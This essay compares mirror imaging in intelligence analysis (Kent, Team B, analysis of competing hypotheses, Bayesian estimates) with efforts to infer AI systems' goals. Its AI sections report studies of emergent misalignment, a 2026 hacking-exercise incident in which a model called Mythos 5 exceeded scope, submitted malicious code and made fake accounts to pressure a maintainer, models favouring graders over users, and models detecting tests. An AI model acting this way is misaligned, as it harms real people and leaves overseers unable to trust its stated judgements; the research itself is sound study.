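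Commenters on the Alignment Forum post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. That is a little unfair, because his 2015 essay mentions the worry that a machine might commandeer energy for one goal and override human safety. Pinker answered that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow", so engineers would have plenty of time to build in safeguards. His reply depended on an incorrect forecast about the pace of AI.

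In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that rational-agent models are themselves idealised from people. On this view, theorists started with human beings, removed the confused thinking, and kept the single decision maker with lasting aims. Someone who assumes that advanced AI will take this form is still thinking of a person, even if they expect it to have a goal no person would have, such as maximising the number of paperclips. Drexler thought AI might instead arrive as a large collection of services, each of which does a limited task and then stops.

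A model developed to explain human behavior can still describe machines accurately. A chess program, for example, fits the rational actor model better than most people do. Drexler's objection shifts the question from what intelligence implies to what companies build, and companies now build agents that work on one task for hours. Such an agent is closer to Bostrom's picture than a translation service is, though it can work on a long task without having a goal that persists after the task ends.

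Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares also reject the opposite analogy. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against treating AI as a simple machine that misunderstands its instructions, like a runaway lawnmower. They expect a new kind of entity that is probably indifferent to people and may kill them as a side effect. This is also a forecast about what AI will want, and showing that other people's analogies are bad does not establish it.

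### Where the human analogy works

Bostrom listed inheritance from a human template as one way to predict an AI's goals. He had in mind a digital copy of a person's brain, which might keep that person's motives. A language model is not such a copy, but it might inherit something from the people whose writing it learned to predict.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea for Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. A model that learns to predict text therefore learns to simulate many characters. Developers then train it further on conversations between a user and an "Assistant", which refines one of these characters into the persona that the model displays. Marks and colleagues think it risky to attribute goals to the network itself but sensible to attribute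 them to the Assistant, much as a reader attributes goals to a character in a novel.

Their best evidence is a result known as emergent misalignment. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, some of them expressing a wish to harm or rule humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for a class on security.

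The persona selection model explains both results. A person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than others to be malicious in general, and a person who writes flawed code on request is not. If training works like Bayesian updating, examples of secret sabotage make malicious personas more probable. Marks and colleagues think this is too strong as a literal description of training. But they also cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that became stronger in the misaligned versions. Strengthening this pattern increased the bad behaviour and weakening it reduced it, which is better evidence than a plausible story because it tests the mechanism directly. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters.

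Still, when Betley's team asked AI safety researchers before publication to rate a list of possible findings, they rated the real ones as highly surprising. The persona account came afterwards, so it deserves less credit than if it had predicted the result. The 2026 experiments by Tice and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues also describe, provide something closer to a successful forecast. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's early training made the finished assistant behave worse, and descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

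Ideas that a model learned from human writing can mislead people investigating its goals. In one case, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Bostrom had used making paperclips as an example of a goal that no human would have, and it has since become common in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training rewarded such a goal. An investigator who took the answer as a confession would have mistaken a human idea of what an AI might want for the model's own goal.

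The persona account also weakens Pinker's reassurance. Domineering motives may have come from primate evolution, but a model could learn them from human writing without evolving. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour the account covers. Models sometimes make mistakes that no educated person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and they attribute these to a network's failed attempt to portray a competent character. This explanation may be right, but it makes the account hard to refute, since almost any inhuman behaviour could count as a failed attempt at human behaviour. Marks and colleagues also grant that networks trained from scratch to play chess or Go pursue a goal without any persona, and that much heavier training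 of language models could produce more goal pursuit of this kind.

One of their own experiments suggests that preferences also affect text outside the Assistant's turns. They wrote a user message that offered a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a vile one if it landed tails, and stopped before giving the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, the model before Assistant training typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds.

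In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), urged more caution. They compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had read human abilities into their animals, relied heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same problems in research on scheming.

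Their criticism applies more to the paperclip answer, which is an anecdote, than to the insecure-code experiment, which compared the same kind of code under two kinds of request. The comparison with chimpanzees also does not show that AI systems have no goals, because the chimpanzees certainly wanted things, even though they lacked the grammar that their trainers saw in them.

### What the 2026 experiments found

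In July 2026, UK AISI gave several AI models hacking exercises with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

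Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a false belief had caused the attack by replaying the episode in a closed simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They took the work summary that the model relied on just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. For each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules.

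After about four additions, Mythos 5 stated more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. After all 16, it still attacked in every observed run. It mostly stopped only when given a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depends partly on the question's wording. Only three models showed it clearly when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, but perhaps partly because it suspected a test of its alignment.

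When a person sincerely says that an act would hurt someone, that is some evidence that he will not do it. The same kind of statement from Mythos 5 was almost no evidence. American officials went wrong in 1998 because they discounted what the BJP had said it would do, while an observer of Mythos 5 would have gone wrong by relying on what it said. Both errors assume that words are connected to conduct in the same way as they are among the people the observer is used to.

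Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", an explanation taken from human psychology. The evidence is that the model's bad arguments all pointed the same way. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding tool. A human programmer who used such a tool would have had the same file, so the file was not diagnostic evidence.

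But people who talk themselves into something have usually noticed the problem first, and explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model. The stated judgements and the attacks also came from separate continuations of the same summary, so a single train of thought may never have contained both. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they could not test this without details of the training. This would explain the gap without supposing that the model was deceiving itself.

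The study of reward-seeking shows how to test a hypothesis about an AI system's goals without relying on what the system says about itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) begins with a well-known example. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. While the coin stayed there, its behaviour would have been the same either way. This problem also arises with a language model that does what its developers want, because it may be pursuing either their aim or the approval of the grader that scores its answers in training.

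The accompanying paper, Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes how the team separated the two. They fine-tuned models on invented documents to teach them that the grader rewarded one thing while users or developers wanted another, then counted how often each model took each side. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

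Training rewarded whatever scored well, and the models favoured the scorer more as training went on. A student who writes for the examiner is a fair human comparison, but the prediction doesn't depend on it. The pattern fits neither Pinker's alpha male nor a paperclip maximiser. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the misbehaviour of current models increasingly looks like this, for instance when they write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, though it calls the pattern "still somewhat incoherent". The o3 result comes from one training run and from beliefs that the researchers had implanted, so it shows that such training can produce this tendency, but not how common the tendency is in the models people use.

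The human analogy fits some results of Anthropic's work on training but not others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also raised the test score, but it did not improve the results of separate audits. The difference resembles that between a pupil who has understood a principle and one who has memorised the answers. Learning to give good advice also improved the models' conduct, a connection that was missing in AISI's replay. But a fictional dilemma is much shorter than a hacking exercise, and in December Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection model, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often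 change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. People's characters also vary with the situation, but someone who had learned to give good advice about harming strangers would not normally need separate training to act on it during long assignments.

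## What reduces the error, and can correcting for it go too far?

The usual advice for avoiding mirror imaging is to put yourself in the other side's place, which psychologists call perspective taking. Kent thought this advice so elementary that he resented hearing it from his critics. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley asked 336 people to guess the results of their experiments on perspective taking, and about two-thirds predicted that it had made participants more accurate.

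Perspective taking did not make people more accurate. In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers' emotions from photographs, told genuine smiles from fake ones or tried to spot liars. In the next nine, they mostly predicted the tastes and opinions of a partner, or of a stranger they knew something about. Some participants were told to put themselves in the other person's shoes, and a control group was not. Across all 25 experiments, the perspective takers did slightly worse, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Few of the individual experiments showed a clear loss, so it is safer to read the results as showing no benefit than as showing harm.

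Perspective taking did make people less self-centred. In one task, a girl puts away her violin and goes out, and her sister then moves it. People who know its new location tend to overestimate the chance that the girl will look there first, much as Kent's staff overestimated what Moscow knew about American opinion. Perspective taking reduced this error. In the other tasks, though, participants replaced their own view with guesses that were no more accurate, and sometimes less. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better by assuming that their spouses agreed with them about everything. Projecting less improves a prediction only when the other person really is different, and an analyst needs information about that person to know whether they are.

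The last experiment tested a way of getting such information. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. Those who used any method they liked got an average of 4.9 answers exactly right. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life got about 4, and those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about all 20 topics got 8.6. People who could ask about only half the topics improved on that half and not on the rest. Eyal and colleagues call asking the partner getting perspective, as opposed to taking it. The participants hardly noticed the difference, since people in every group thought they had got between 12 and 15 answers right.

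Asking was bound to work here because the partners knew their own opinions and had no reason to hide them, whereas the Soviet government in 1962 had strong reasons to hide what it thought. But asking also includes reading what the other side has already published, which would have helped analysts understand the BJP.

### Acting out the conflict

Judging smiles is very different from predicting a government's decision. In *Role Thinking* (2011), the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested a task closer to the second. They asked people to think about how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, and then to predict what the parties would decide. Random guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time. Second-year students were right 33 per cent of the time, and naval postgraduates, whom Green and Armstrong counted as experts, were right 31 per cent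 of the time.

Green and Armstrong then had groups of novices play the different parties and deal with one another. The groups' decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time.

*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement for Forecasting*, an earlier study of eight conflicts by Green, gives the nearest figure for people who simply use their own judgement. Students using unaided judgement were right 32 per cent of the time and game theorists 31 per cent, while simulated interaction again did much better, at 62 per cent. The two sets of conflicts differ, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but thinking oneself into a role seems to add almost nothing to ordinary judgement. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), experts who relied on unaided judgement also did little better than novices.

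One likely reason role-playing helps is that each side's choice depends on how the other responds, and one person finds it hard to imagine several rounds of this. Kent, who scorned the mock Kremlin, was probably too quick to dismiss role-playing in general. But somebody has to write the descriptions of the players' roles. If Kent's staff had written Khrushchev's, they would presumably have given him a sound grasp of American opinion, and the players would have started from the staff's own mistake.

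Some evidence also supports comparison with past cases. In a test on eight conflicts, unaided experts were right 32 per cent of the time, while experts who listed similar conflicts and worked out what each implied were right 46 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 60 per cent among those who could think of at least two similar conflicts and had direct experience of the closest one.

### What structured techniques improve

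Intelligence agencies have mostly relied on methods that an analyst can use at a desk. The best known is Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each item is with each explanation. The analyst removes items that fit every explanation equally well, because they do not help distinguish between them. The analyst then counts only the inconsistencies, and the explanation with the fewest is the most likely.

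Another technique, the key assumptions check, requires analysts to list the beliefs a judgement depends on and question each one. Kent's staff could have listed their assumption about how well Moscow understood the American mood.

Two papers in 2018 and 2019 reported a randomised trial of ACH with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half learned the method and used it on an invented problem, and the other half worked on it however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They were told the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in each, so the researchers could calculate the right answer, a 46 per cent chance that he came from the Conda tribe.

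Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, found that the probabilities given by analysts using the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work. Of those using ACH, 36 per cent chose the right tribe, compared with 33 per cent of the control group. Only three of the 25 ACH users took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 in the control group.

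ACH users were much better at recognising which facts were useful, but this did not make their answers more accurate. Part of the reason may be ACH's scoring rule, which ignores evidence that supports a hypothesis. Most of the analysts seem to have disliked the rule, since only five of the 25 followed it.

The trial was small, and it left out the step where ACH might help most with mirror imaging, which is listing the possible explanations. An analyst who mirror-images may never think of the right explanation, or may dismiss it at once, but participants were given all four possibilities. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. That is reasonable for weighing evidence, but it doesn't settle whether ACH helps people think of explanations. A larger trial, in which 191 law students investigated a suspect, also found that ACH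 gave no advantage in searching for evidence or judging the suspect's guilt.

Mandel and colleagues got a much larger improvement by adjusting the analysts' probabilities and averaging them. Many analysts had given the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100 per cent. Making each analyst's figures total 100 per cent, and then averaging across all 50 analysts, cut the error by 61 per cent. Averaging cancels out mistakes that point in different directions, and it reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. Averaging would do little about mirror imaging, because colleagues from the same country are likely to project the same assumptions.

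The evidence that listing assumptions reduces the error is weaker. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* describes a review of a small sample of intelligence reports. The minority that used structured techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes, but some of them still left their key assumptions unclear. The techniques may have broadened the analysis, or more careful analysts may have chosen to use them. An analyst can list only the assumptions he notices, and, as Smith found with Kent's staff, knowing about mirror imaging does not guarantee that he will notice it in his own work.

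### Where the error enters a calculation

Dhami and colleagues suggest Bayes' rule as an alternative to ACH. Analysts who use it start with the odds they would have given before seeing the evidence, then multiply by a likelihood ratio for each new fact. This ratio is the probability of seeing the fact if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × likelihood ratio …

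Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a government is racing to AGI or putting deployment first, and starts out thinking the two are equally likely. The numbers here are invented. The government publishes a plan that mentions AGI. The analyst puts the probability of this at 0.9 for a racing government and 0.7 for a deployment-first one, since a distant goal is easy to mention. The ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. The government also has no centralised programme to gather computing power. The analyst puts the probability of this at 0.2 if the government is racing and 0.8 if it is putting deployment first, a ratio of 0.25. The odds of racing are then 1 × 1.29 × 0.25, or about 0.32 to 1, a probability of about 24 per cent.

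A colleague agrees about everything except the plan. She has mostly heard about AGI from people who expect it within years, so she assumes that only a racing government would be likely to mention it, and puts the probability that a deployment-first government would do so at 0.1. Her ratio for the plan is 9, and she concludes that the government is probably racing.

| Assumption (invented numbers) | Plan mentions AGI: if racing / if deployment first | No centralised compute: if racing / if deployment first | Probability of racing |
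|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind of government might mention AGI | 0.9 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 24% |
| Only a racing government would mention AGI | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 69% |
| A racing government might leave compute to firms | 0.9 / 0.7 | 0.6 / 0.8 | 49% |

The first two analysts have the same facts, prior odds and rule. They disagree because they make different guesses about how a government unlike their own would behave, and mirror imaging can distort those guesses. The first analyst may be projecting too. If she expects a racing government to gather its computing power in one place because an American lab would, then 0.2 is too low. Raising it to 0.6, as in the third row of the table, brings the probability of racing back to about even.

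Using Bayes' rule gets analysts to write their numbers down, though it doesn't establish which numbers are right. (The simple multiplication also assumes that the two facts are independent under each hypothesis.) Someone who knows how the Chinese government writes its plans can then object to the 0.1, and could help with evidence such as the wording of China's latest Five-Year Plan.

### Team B and the opposite error

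Spellman (2011), in *Individual Reasoning*, compares biases to leaks and warns that fixing one may cause others to appear. This happened in a well-known attempt to correct for mirror imaging.

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, let outside experts write a rival assessment of Soviet strategic aims using the same secret information as the CIA. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the group, which became known as Team B. Team B accused the agency's estimators of mirror imaging, because they had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack, as Americans did. Team B argued that Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

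The charge had some basis. American estimates had understated the growth of Soviet missile forces in the 1960s, and Soviet military writers did discuss how to win a nuclear war. But Team B overstated several Soviet capabilities. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was less than half that. It also exaggerated Soviet progress towards missile defences using lasers and particle beams.

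Team B's treatment of submarines was worse than a bad forecast. The team found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect American submarines without relying on sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed a system for doing so anyway. The absence of evidence should have lowered the odds at least a little, because a deployed system is more likely to leave traces than one that does not exist. Team B came close to treating the absence as equally likely whether or not the system existed, and an analyst who does this with every missing piece of evidence can never discover that the threat is smaller than he feared.

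Pipes explained Soviet aims by Russian history as well as communist doctrine. Such an explanation becomes essentialism when it replaces evidence about what particular leaders want, and it can be as hard to dislodge as mirror imaging. Team B may have been right that the CIA's analysts were projecting, but like Eyal's perspective takers, it replaced the projection with something no more accurate.

### What China researchers advise

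Fifteen scholars, most at Western European universities, described both mirror imaging and overcorrection in interviews about how to do good research on China. One complained that Westerners expect every country to move from economic growth to a plural society and then to multi-party politics. Another was tired of students who explain Chinese behavior by citing Confucianism, and said, "Show me actual data." Many also warned against treating China as a single actor, or every decision as Xi Jinping's.

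They disagreed about how far the study of China needs its own methods. One said that if a standard of social science doesn't work in China, something is wrong with the standard. Another said that using a theory built around election campaigns to explain Chinese politics was like "eating soup with a fork". Both can be right, since a good general theory ought to cover countries without competitive elections.

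Most of the interviewees thought it was important to know Mandarin, though they disagreed about how well, and one thought it was not that important. Machine translation is useful for deciding whether a document is worth reading, but one interviewee warned that a familiar-looking concept may mean something different in Chinese. Another objected that British university reading lists are mostly work by non-Chinese authors, so students miss debates among Chinese academics.

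The interviewees also recommended personal contacts in China, which take time to build. One spent the first six months of a year's fieldwork getting access to the right people. But some researchers avoid sensitive topics for fear of losing access. Others feel the opposite pressure, and one said that a book's editor had wanted a chapter to be more critical of China than the evidence warranted.

Nobody has checked whether people who follow this advice make better predictions, and the interviewers found most of the scholars through their own networks. But the advice fits the experiment with couples, where asking helped people only on the topics they asked about. Someone who reads Chinese policy documents will get better at estimating how often they mention AGI, but may learn nothing about what Xi privately thinks of it.

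### Testing AI systems

Asking is a weaker check on an AI system than on a person. Eyal and colleagues note that even people's explanations of their own mental processes can be misleading. What a language model says can also be a poor guide to what it does, as with Mythos 5. Its answers may still help analysts decide what to test.

AI researchers have one advantage over analysts of foreign governments. A developer can put the actual model into a situation hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, whereas Green and Armstrong had to use students in place of the real decision makers. The most useful situations are those in which rival hypotheses predict different actions, as in the reward-seeking experiment by Højmark and colleagues.

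This advantage shrinks if the model can tell it is being tested. A model that wants to look good to its evaluators and one that shares their aims would then both behave well, so good behaviour would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Researchers can try to make their tests more realistic, but they also need to avoid Team B's mistake of assuming hidden motives rather than testing for them. If they explain every good result as a performance, no result could count in the model's favour.
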